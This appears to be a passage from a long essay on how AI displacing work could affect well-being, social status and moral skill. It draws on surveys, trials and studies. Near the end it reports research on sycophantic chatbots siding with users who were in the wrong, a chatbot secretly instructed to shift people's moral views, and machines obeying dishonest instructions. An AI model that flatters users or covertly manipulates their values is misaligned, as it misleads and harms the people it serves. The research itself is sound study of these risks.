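Studies of cash payments in richer countries look less alarming. In a trial published by the non-profit OpenResearch in 2024, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but this improvement had faded by the second. In Sweden, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that winners of large lottery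 prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though their mental health had changed much less.

Money and a little more leisure don't seem to have disorganised these people's lives. But most of them kept working, and so did their neighbours. Durkheim's theory is about windfalls that upset the expectations of a whole society, and one lottery winner in a street doesn't change what the neighbours consider normal. So a study of a few thousand scattered people might find no harm even if Durkheim was right.

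The experiment that Kasy and Lehner evaluated took place in Marienthal itself, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most participants worked for a new social enterprise, doing work such as gardening, carpentry, childcare and planning a cycle path. Nobody offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down.

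Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early starters had jobs, they were doing better than the others on all the benefits Jahoda had described. A year later, the gains had largely persisted when participants were compared with unemployed people in similar towns. Physical health hardly changed, which makes it less likely that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

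The Austrian results are closer to what might happen in a rich country, but the early starters also had higher incomes than the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of work. The jobs were unusually good. Staff fitted them to each person's health, interests and family duties, and participants could propose their own projects.

### Would the harm outlast the norm?

Unemployed people may suffer partly because they are breaking a social norm that people should work. If AI put most people out of work, that norm might disappear, and being unemployed might then cause less suffering.

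The economist Andrew Clark tested this idea in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), using several years of British survey data. Unemployment did less damage to men's well-being when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner was. Similarly, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that Germans who had been unemployed for a long time became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though they had no job before or after. Once they retired, other people no longer expected them to work.

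The norm also seems to be weakening, at least in Britain. CIPD's *Good Work Index 2026* (2026), a survey by the British professional body for human resources, reports that the importance people place on work in their lives has fallen steadily since the series began.

Other evidence suggests that the harm can persist even when most people are out of work. Nearly everyone in Marienthal was unemployed, and they still became apathetic, although poverty may account for that. In the refugee camps, only 11% of the people in the experiment had worked in the previous month. Men without work still seem to have felt that they were failing their families, so people can evidently keep believing in a norm for years after they lose the means to follow it.

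Retired people can also feel that they have earned their leisure, and their children's jobs and their grandchildren's school terms still give their year a rhythm. A 25-year-old in a generation that had never worked would have neither advantage, though she also would not feel the shame of having lost a job.

The harm that unemployed people suffer today probably overstates the harm to a society that had got used to living without work. It may be a fair guide to the first decade or two, when most adults would have been brought up to expect to work. The length of that period would depend on how soon people agreed on new expectations of one another.

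### What people say they want

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries, 52% chose a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% chose one with guaranteed income. The researchers recruited participants online, and 67% were under 35, so the sample does not represent the world's population. The jobs option also included shorter hours and better conditions, which makes it more attractive than most real jobs. Only 27% of participants considered their present job a good one.

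Americans would prefer a job guarantee to a basic income if robots and AI did almost all paid work, according to a poll of 12,000 people described in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Even among younger people, fewer than 30% thought being free to pursue their interests would be good.

People may prefer jobs because they doubt the income would arrive. An outside expert, commenting on the global survey in TIME (2026), thinks people are more confident of getting ahead through work than of receiving a good, stable income from an AI economy. A fairer test would have respondents assume the payments were certain.

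In the More in Common survey, Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their present job (*What is Work For?*, 2026). A minority refused every offer, but the majority would have left for their full salary or less. The median answer was 70% of salary among people who worked mainly for the pay and 80% among those who valued the work for its own sake. Most of that gap disappeared once Jacobs controlled for factors such as income, occupation and country.

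Jacobs also asked what people would do with their time. Of those who worked mainly for the pay, 79% chose leisure or travel. Of those who valued the work itself, 57% would volunteer or care for someone. About a third of the people Jacobs classified had rated two or three motives equally highly, so these groups are less distinct than they sound. Jacobs broke the ties in favour of the rarer motive, which tends to increase the share of people who seem to work for something other than money. The results were similar without the tie-breaking.

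Most workers would give up their jobs if paid their salary or less, and most people in the other surveys want a society with jobs. These findings are compatible because a person can want to leave their own job and still want to live among people who have jobs. In the global survey, 59% agreed that a society without work would run too much risk of crime and drug problems, which is a worry about what other people would do. If many people think this way, their individual choices could end a norm that they would have voted to keep.

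### Basic income, guaranteed jobs and shorter hours

A basic income, which the government pays to everyone whether or not they work, replaces the pay from a job but leaves recipients to find a job's other benefits, such as daily structure, for themselves. A job guarantee replaces both the pay and the other benefits, at least in part. Shorter working hours would spread the remaining paid work among more people, so that more of them keep some pay and some of the other benefits.

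| Function of work | Basic income | Job guarantee | Shorter hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Only if people create it | Yes | Yes, but weaker |
| Social contact | Only if people seek it | Yes | Yes, but less of it |
| Collective purpose | Through volunteering or care | If the work is useful | Yes, while employers need people |
| Status and identity | Little while jobs remain the norm | Some, unless others look down on the jobs | Mostly kept |
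| Regular activity | Only if people choose it | Yes | Yes, but less of it |

People with a basic income would not have to create all this alone. Muslims who pray five times a day have a timetable that no employer gave them, and so do football supporters whose team plays on Saturdays. But such institutions work because many people take part, and a payment into each person's bank account does not bring them together. A basic income would therefore suit people who already belong to a group better than the man in the first example, who had left his choir.

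The job guarantee has the best direct evidence in its favour, but its weak point is the sense of purpose it gives workers. The Austrian participants built and mended things that their town could use. If robots could do the same work better at lower cost, the town would be arranging jobs for the workers' sake, and the workers would presumably know it. As in Gans's model, the mere existence of the machine might make the work feel pointless. That may matter less than it seems. Hussam and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of people in jobs that sociologists regard as useless or alienating still found them meaningful, although none of those people worked beside a machine that could do their job.

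Shorter hours may preserve more of the benefits of work than one would expect. The refugees' job took only about seven and a half hours a week. In Britain, Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that people who went from having no job to working up to eight hours a week had better mental health, and that longer hours brought no clear further benefit. People choose or lose jobs for many reasons, so this finding doesn't prove that eight hours are enough, but it suggests that a society could automate most of its work and still keep many of these benefits if it shared out the remaining work.

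Shorter working hours would also have to give most people the same time off. If five friends each get a weekday off at random, the chance that they all get the same one is 1 in 625. If the whole country has Fridays off, they can meet every week. Employers would probably prefer to spread the days off so they can stay open, so a shared free day would need a law or a strong custom, as the weekend did.

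## Loss of social status

Status, the esteem a person receives relative to other people, is one of the benefits of work on Jahoda's list. A government could give everyone an income, a useful job and the same Friday off, but status is hard to distribute equally because praise given to everyone doesn't set anyone apart.

Status often comes with income and power, but people can have one without the others. A village priest may be poor but respected, and an official who can refuse building permits may have power over people who look down on him. Status also differs from self-respect, which is a person's own opinion of himself. A retired miner may be proud of his forty years underground even if younger people are not impressed by them.

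In the four-country survey by Jacobs, status was the main motive for 17% of the workers whose motives were clear enough to classify. The median guaranteed income for which they would have left their jobs was 60% of salary, the lowest of any group. More than half said they would then look for other paid work or start a business. Jacobs suggests that they saw the income as security while they pursued something more prestigious, though this explains only part of the difference between them and the other groups. People who want status don't seem very attached to the particular job that provides it, but this helps them only if they can earn status elsewhere.

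### Positional goods

A positional good is a good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Economic growth can give every family a washing machine, but not the only house on a quiet lake. Hirsch applied the same reasoning to education. A degree helps a job applicant stand out if the other applicants don't have one. Once they all do, employers ask for a master's, and everyone has spent years studying without improving their position relative to the others.

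Robert Frank, another economist, argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people compare themselves mostly with those near them. A cashier may not care about a billionaire abroad but will notice her brother-in-law's new car. Frank thought people would even give up income for local rank, so that a firm's best workers accept less pay than their work is worth in return for being at the top. When Solnick and Hemenway (1998) surveyed people at Harvard's school of public health, about half said they would rather earn $50,000 where others earned $25,000 than $100,000 where others earned $200,000. The choice was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if they had to give up the $50,000.

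AI could make everyone richer without satisfying the wish that Keynes described, to stand above others. If AI made ordinary goods ten times cheaper, people would have more money left to bid for the only house on a lake, but the same family would probably win. AI could also make some signs of merit less reliable. A well-written letter of application used to be evidence of a careful applicant, but it is very weak evidence if an AI writes everyone's.

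### Whether AI can lower status overall

AI could reduce status overall, even though status is relative, because people belong to several rankings and care more about some than others. In a single ranking with fixed members, there would be no overall loss, because one person can fall only if another rises.

Suppose Ana is the best singer in a village, Ben is the best carpenter and Carla is the best doctor. Each cares mostly about their own field. Then an AI arrives that sings, builds and diagnoses better than any of them. The table shows the highest rank each of them holds under three ways of comparing.

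| How the villagers compare | Ana | Ben | Carla | First places held by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fields, people only | 1st | 1st | 1st | 3 |
| Three fields, with the AI counted | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 0 |
| One ranking, by wealth | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | 1 |

If the villagers compare themselves only with other people, their ranks stay the same. If they also count the AI, all three drop a place and no human moves up. The argument that every fall is someone else's rise fails here because only the AI rises, and it presumably gets nothing out of being admired.

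Ranking people by wealth can lower their status even though the AI isn't included in the ranking. If machines do all the useful work, the villagers might stop caring who can sing or build and compare only what people own. Ben, the richest, would keep his first place, but Ana and Carla would lose theirs. This would happen even if Ben were only slightly richer than the others, so the problem is separate from the concentration of wealth.

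Total esteem can also fall without any change in rank, because people admire a performance partly for itself. An audience would applaud Ana even if she were the only singer in the village. If listeners began to suspect that every singer's songs came from an AI, they might applaud all of them less. People can also lose esteem by dropping out of the rankings altogether, like the man who left his choir and no longer has anyone there to admire his voice.

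AI would reduce the overall esteem people receive if they started treating machines as rivals, if many status rankings shrank to a few, if people could no longer tell who deserves credit, or if they stopped meeting others who might admire them. New rankings could offset the loss.

### Losing a job to a machine

People seem reluctant to treat machines as rivals. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, asked people to imagine a firm that could replace its workers with either new employees or robots. According to Workplace Insight (2019), a trade news site, 67% preferred new employees when other people would lose their jobs, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own.

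The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that losing a job to a machine does less damage to people's sense of self-worth than losing it to another person, because people compare themselves less with machines. The 11 studies covered more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America, and the pattern also appeared among people who had recently lost their jobs. Participants also felt less threatened by a human successor who relied on AI than by one who did not.

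The same participants thought that being replaced by a robot threatened their standing less than being replaced by a person, but was worse for their economic future, since other employers could buy robots too. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) notes that the threat to the self was consistently stronger than the economic threat.

These situations were mostly imagined, and in 2019 it was easy not to envy a robot. An office worker might more readily compare herself with an AI that answers her colleagues' questions in the same chat window. But there is some recent evidence of the same reluctance. In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), people who exercised alongside an AI peer found it gentler to compare themselves with the AI than with a human, and had trouble feeling that they were really competing with it.

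However, ignoring the machine doesn't protect anyone's place among people. A welder may feel no envy of the robot that took his job, but his neighbours still have jobs and he doesn't. Researchers have studied this kind of loss by comparing people or places more exposed to robots or cheap imports with those less exposed:

- Health: O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) found that the spread of robots between 1993 and 2007 raised death rates among Americans aged 45 to 54. They linked it to overdoses and suicides, among other causes.
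- Family: Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) found that where foreign competition reduced young American men's earnings relative to young women's, fewer people married and fewer had children.
- Politics: Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that people in 13 western European countries who were more exposed to robots gave more support to the radical right. Colantone and Stanig (2018) had found a similar effect of Chinese imports.

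Lost income probably explains much of the effect on deaths. Among middle-aged men, the effect was weaker where unemployment benefits and public health insurance were more generous, and benefits help a man's finances more than his social status. The effect on marriage is harder to interpret because a man who earns less can provide less and also has lower status, and a study of relative earnings can't separate the two.

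Social status seems to matter most in politics. Jacobs points out that workers exposed to automation have often turned to right-wing populists, many of whom don't support more generous welfare, and that welfare payments have not prevented this. If these workers had only lost money, they should have voted for parties that promised to give them more. Kurer (2020) followed workers in household surveys and found that support for right-wing populists came mainly from people who had kept routine jobs in shrinking occupations. These people still had their wages but could see their social status falling.

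Anelli and his colleagues, however, still found a link between robots and radical-right support after accounting for how much people felt their status was threatened, so status is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Jacobs's survey, people who worked mainly for the pay were the most negative about AI's political effects overall. But among workers who valued their work for status, purpose or company, expecting AI to damage jobs in their industry was linked to a steeper rise in political pessimism than among other workers. The survey can't show whether the expectation caused the pessimism.

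In all of these shocks, some towns lost their factories while others prospered, and some workers lost their jobs while their neighbours kept theirs. An AI that made nearly everyone's skills redundant at once would change people's relative positions less, much as unemployment hurts less where it is common.

### Chess and Go

The best human chess players are more famous than ever, although computers overtook them in the 1990s. Magnus Carlsen, who became world champion 16 years after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, is a celebrity in Norway, and far more people watch him than watch computers play each other.

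Chess players have kept their prestige even though machines play better, partly because spectators want to see what a person can do under pressure and have no practical need for the best move. But a patient wants a correct diagnosis and may not care who makes it. Chess is therefore a good guide to how AI could affect status in sport and live music, but a poor guide for medicine or accountancy.

Chess also has reliable ways to establish who made the moves. The players sit in a hall, and organisers search them for phones. Players quickly lose esteem when people doubt that they chose their own moves. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to a young American whom he suspected of cheating. Nobody showed that the American had received help in that game, but people continued to suspect him for months.

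Individual players can still take a machine's superiority badly. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired three years later and explained that even if he became the best, there was an entity he could not defeat. He had begun to compare himself with AlphaGo, although it had not taken his place among human players. Younger professionals adapted by studying the moves that AI programs prefer. The South Korean player Shin Jin-seo, nicknamed "Shintelligence" because he plays so much like an AI program, became the world number one.

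### Theoretical computer science in 2026

In theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can do efficiently, researchers earn esteem mainly by proving theorems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes that his wife, the theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof of a conjecture for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem of her career. Aaronson saw one consolation in the conjecture being true, as she had always maintained while many colleagues doubted it. The other was that everyone in the field who cared about solving well-defined problems was now "in the same boat". This second consolation again relies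 on status being relative, since theorists who all lose status together keep the same ranking among themselves.

It has become harder to tell how researchers rank. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and an accepted paper there can make a young researcher's name. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI now allows people to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee worried about a flood of papers, mediocre work, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. STOC had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027 and lists 1,665.

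The committee responded with several experimental rules. Each author may submit at most five papers, publicly and under their own name, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. Anyone, including reviewers, may use AI, but they are expected to say how. The video serves roughly the same purpose as the playing hall in chess, though less well, because it shows that an author understands a proof but not that the author found it.

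It may also change what the field rewards. The committee says reviewers still judge the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Lance Fortnow, a theorist and former department chair, worries in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that judging by video will hurt non-native English speakers.

Hiring committees have a similar problem. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) asks how to assess an author's part in a paper that AI helped write, and whether departments will end up rewarding good prompting and access to expensive models. Disclosing AI use won't settle this, because once disclosures affect careers, people will word them carefully or mislead. Recommendation letters have also become less informative, since AI seems to write many of them. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, Gasarch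 (2026) writes that at STOC, by contrast, a disclosure doesn't count against a paper, as he understands the rules. That gives authors no reason to lie, but he can't see what anyone is supposed to do with the information.

Some of the problems with how theorists award esteem are older than AI. Theorists have long listed authors alphabetically, which hides who did what, and Fortnow complains that departments were already counting papers instead of reading them. He quotes a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. If departments follow this advice, the field may end up with a better way of awarding esteem than it had before AI.

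Jobs remain even though the old signs of merit have disappeared. In Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026), Fortnow reports that quite a few departments are advertising several posts and expects the strongest theory students to find good positions, though the next tier may struggle. So people can keep their salaries while becoming less certain of others' esteem. The same could happen to anyone judged by a finished product, such as an essayist or a programmer.

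Workers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower their social status. In *AI in the Workplace* (2026), a small interview study, one of the IT workers expected to lose standing because the public would believe that AI did the work. All eight service workers expected to gain standing because people would know that they could work with AI.

### The value of expertise

People often admire an occupation because few can do it, so its status depends partly on which of its tasks machines take over. Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that pay depends on this too, because some tasks in a job need more expertise than others. If a machine does the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and they earn more. If it does the difficult tasks, more people can do the job and wages fall.

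Accounting clerks and inventory clerks illustrate the two cases. Computers took over much of the routine work that both did 40 years ago. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with complex reconciliations. Their wages rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%. Scanners and software took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, leaving them mostly with counting and stocking. Their wages fell 13% and their numbers rose 175%.

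Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall.

By this reasoning, an AI that fills in doctors' forms would make the profession more exclusive, while one that diagnoses patients would open it to people with less training. Patients might benefit from the second change while doctors lost status. Pay isn't the same as esteem, however. One person in the interview study thought the "aura about doctors" would fade if AI suggested medications, while another thought the remaining respect would be more genuine.

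New kinds of expertise will probably appear, as web design and data science did, but Autor and Thompson warn that new expertise usually benefits people other than those whose skills lost value. A radiologist whose skill loses its value is unlikely to become an AI researcher. They also consider a future in which machines make human expertise economically worthless. The order in which AI automates tasks would then no longer matter, and people would have to base esteem on something other than scarce, useful skills.

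Fewer people seem to be entering occupations that have carried prestige. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The missing white-collar jobs are mostly the result of reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

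AI is only a possible cause. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole, which points towards AI. But those industries may differ in other ways, such as how much they overhired.

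If the pattern continues, the loss of status will be easy to overlook. An accountant who loses her job can still call herself an accountant, and her friends know what she has lost. A graduate whom no firm ever hires has no such title, though he may feel the difference in status when he meets his former classmates.

### New sources of esteem

An obvious objection is that people can invent new rankings. They already compete at growing marrows and solving Rubik's cubes. If 1,000 people each joined three clubs of ten members, there would be 300 clubs and 300 first places, compared with one first place in a single ranking of everyone. Jacobs similarly describes the labour market as a "heterarchy" of many competing rankings. Electricians and professors can each believe that their own kind of work matters most.

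Coming first is worth little, though, if nobody else cares about the contest. The best cube-solver in a club of ten may feel like a failure at a family dinner where everyone asks what he does for a living. Jacobs notes that rankings of occupations tend to persist across generations. People whose occupations lose their place may therefore live for decades among others who still use the old ranking.

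Local esteem is less fragile because it rests on people who know each other. A man who runs the village football team well has the respect of thirty families, and it doesn't matter to them that an AI could pick a better side. Esteem within such a group, Frank's small pond, could survive very capable machines. But it depends on people spending time together, and AI companions and personalised entertainment may reduce that time. Relying on local esteem can also be hard on people whom their neighbours dislike.

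Society could also honour care and service more. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three American presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments, and argues that plentiful jobs let workers demand better wages and conditions. Care has an advantage as a source of esteem because people don't have to outdo others to earn it. For example, a woman who visits her housebound neighbour every day earns his gratitude even if others would be better visitors.

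Esteem is harder to create than jobs. In spring 2020, people across Britain applauded health workers and carers from their doorsteps every Thursday for ten weeks, but in 2022 nurses went on strike over pay. Higher wages might help raise the standing of care work, since people often take pay as a sign of importance. Capable robots could make this harder by taking over the lifting and washing, but they would also leave carers more time for conversation, which the people they care for may value most.

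## Moral deskilling

A carer learns from washing and lifting people as well as from talking to them. She learns to tell when an old man is ashamed, when a joke will help, and how to get him into the bath without bullying him. If a robot does the washing, she has more time to talk to him but fewer chances to learn these skills.

Moral deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to notice, judge and act on moral considerations. Green defines it more narrowly in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, as a loss of skill at making moral decisions. But noticing matters at least as much, because nobody can decide a question they haven't noticed. A manager may fail to notice that her remark has hurt someone, or she may notice and know what she should say but be unable to say it.

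### Vallor's argument

The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argued that automated weapons could deskill soldiers, and in 2015 Vallor extended the argument to other technologies, including robot carers. Wong (2019), in *Rituals and Machines*, explains the 2015 version, which goes roughly like this:

1. Acting well takes skill as well as good intentions.
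2. People acquire moral skill by practising it repeatedly and getting feedback, much as they learn a craft.
3. Practice needs occasions, meaning situations in which a person has to work out what to do and then do it.
4. When people delegate these situations to machines, they have fewer occasions.
5. So people who delegate enough of them will lose moral skill, or never acquire it.

Vallor illustrates the first step with honesty. An honest person avoids lying, but she also knows whom to tell the truth, when, and how much of it. A well-meaning doctor who lacks this skill can deliver a cancer diagnosis so badly that the patient remembers it with horror. Vallor follows Aristotle in thinking that virtue requires skill. Skill isn't enough, though, since a con man may also read people well.

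The second step is more controversial, because people may be able to learn to judge well by reading and thinking. The Australian National University's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, a research proposal by the philosopher Seth Lazar and colleagues, responds that judging well requires sensitivity to the details of a situation, which people rarely have without experience. This is convincing for tasks like breaking bad news, but less so for questions like whether to eat meat, where reading an argument may improve someone's judgement more than years of deciding what to eat.

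The fourth step matters less the more occasions people still have to exercise moral judgment. A recruiter whose AI sorts the job applications no longer has to decide which applicants deserve a chance, but she still has colleagues, children and a difficult neighbour. If moral skill carries over from one part of life to another, dealing with them may keep her in practice. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people depends on how they use it, and mentions the 1920s fear that the telephone would leave people isolated and unable to deal with one another.

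Children may be more at risk than adults. A man who starts letting an AI settle his quarrels at 50 has had decades of practice, but a girl who has had an assistant since she was eight may never have settled a quarrel herself. Charles Ess, who writes on digital ethics, calls this "no-skilling".

Vallor doubts that having a person approve each of a machine's decisions would preserve much moral skill, at least in war. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto a strike and may be watching dozens or hundreds of drones at once. People also tend to trust a computer's judgement over their own. And a supervisor needs experience of making similar decisions to know when to overrule the machine. Today's officers may have that experience from before the machines arrived, but their successors would have to get it somewhere else.

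Lazar and colleagues add a separate argument about reasons. If an AI replaced a country's highest court and announced only who had won, lawyers would learn to predict its rulings and gradually stop thinking about what makes a ruling right. The argument applies less to chatbots, which give reasons whenever someone asks. But reading a reason takes less effort than finding one, and the reason a chatbot gives may not be what produced its answer.

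### Directions and apologies

A driver who has followed GPS directions for ten years may be unable to find his way across town without them. He has lost a skill, but nobody objects on moral grounds. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the similar example of a sailor who no longer navigates by the stars in *Who's in Charge?*. They consider this loss harmless because the sailor can still see the world accurately and act on his values.

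Suppose Nadia has snapped at a colleague, Tom, in front of a client. If she writes her own apology, she has to work out what she did, how it looked to him, and whether explaining that she was tired would sound like an excuse. Instead she asks an AI for an apology and sends it unchanged. It may be better than anything she would have written, and Tom may forgive her. But she never had to imagine the meeting from his side, and doing so might have stopped her from snapping again.

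One such message does no lasting damage, and someone who freezes at the thought of apologising may learn from a good example. The concern is doing this for years. Nadia could also write a draft herself and ask the AI whether it sounds defensive, which would give her both the practice and the feedback that Vallor argues people need.

The apology also differs from the directions because Tom wants Nadia to have understood what she did, and a machine can't do that for her. A passenger just wants to arrive, no matter who found the route. Directions can still involve a small moral choice, though. An app may send hundreds of cars past a primary school to save each driver two minutes, while a driver who planned his own route might have considered the children.

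The driver has lost a general cognitive skill, and researchers have studied such losses far more than losses of moral skill. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers, including some that link GPS to weaker spatial memory. Only 21 of the papers were about AI, and most of these relied on self-reports. Although the review was limited to harms, it describes the overall effects on memory as typically small.

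Moral deskilling is different from a change of values. If an AI persuades Nadia that apologies are a sign of weakness, her values have changed, perhaps for the worse, but she may be as perceptive as ever about how Tom feels. In moral deskilling, she still believes that she owes people an apology when she hurts them, but she no longer notices when she has hurt them.

Danaher worries that people could become mainly moral patients, who receive good or bad treatment, and stop being moral agents, who act and are responsible for what they do. A person can become a patient without losing any skill. If robots took over a food bank, a volunteer who knew how to give people groceries without embarrassing them would still have that skill, but would have nobody to use it on. After ten years without practice she might lose the skill too, so becoming a patient can lead to deskilling.

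### What people already delegate

The largest study of how people hand moral matters over to AI covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, had AI models rate the conversations so that nobody needed to read them. They looked for the potential for three kinds of distortion:

- Distorted beliefs: the AI could leave the user with a false picture of reality, for example by confirming that his relatives are spying on him.
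- Distorted value judgements: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- Distorted actions: the user lets the AI decide or script what to do about something that matters to him, such as ending a relationship.

Severe cases were rare. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common, especially in private matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

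In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, nearly all users asked the AI for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few disagreed with its answer. In some conversations about romance, users asked for the exact words to send, then came back with the reply and asked for the next message, sometimes more than 100 times.

People also seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. But ratings were lower than average when users had evidently acted against their own values or judgement. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. A company that trained its AI on ratings given at the time would therefore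 tend to miss regret that came later.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600, and no clear case in which a user had adopted a distorted value judgement. They think the true figures are higher, because people who regret a message may not return to tell the AI.

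The study provides even less evidence about skill. It examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a man who asked for a script in December could have written his own message a year earlier. It is good evidence that some people delegate the occasions on which Vallor's argument depends, but not that they get worse at handling them. Some of these people might otherwise have asked a sister what to write, or written nothing, in which case they didn't lose much practice by using the AI.

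### Experiments on advice, persuasion and delegation

Sycophantic advice can make people less willing to put things right after a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but in 51% of cases the models told them they were not at fault.

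The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people talked with an AI for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second experiment to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version of the AI.

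| Effect of the sycophantic AI compared with the other version | Imagined dispute | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 1.45 points on the seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 0.49 points in the real ones. The figure for real disputes is the better guide to what happens when people have something at stake. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

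These experiments show that an AI can worsen someone's judgement of a particular quarrel. Nobody tested the participants on a new dispute without the AI, so we don't know whether they became worse at judging quarrels in general. Both groups also talked to an AI, and the more candid version may have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. We therefore can't tell whether AI advice is worse than no advice, or than advice from a loyal friend who also takes one's side.

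Short conversations with a chatbot can also change moral judgements for at least two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and four with a chatbot that talked about other things.

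The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts that a participant had rated above the midpoint of the scale, and for strictness on acts rated below it. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts it defended had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues put the initial drop at 0.83 standard deviations, which is large. For the 26 people it also urged to be stricter about some act, ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them.

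Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. A more basic problem is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time, and the comparison cases started near the middle, so they had little room to drift. The researchers report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation. Choosing the direction of the push at random would have made the design stronger.

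Even if the effect is as large as it looks, it is a change of values or opinions. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument about nepotism may be using her moral skill rather than losing it. The result is still relevant to deskilling because people who are out of practice might be easier to persuade, but the experiment didn't compare practised with unpractised people.

Delegating a task to a machine can make people behave less honestly. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025) in which people asked for more dishonesty when they could give a machine a general goal, or examples to learn from, than when they had to spell out each action. A man who earns more for reporting higher dice rolls may not want to write "when I roll a three, report a six", but may find it easier to tell a machine to maximise his earnings.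 The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human helpers did.

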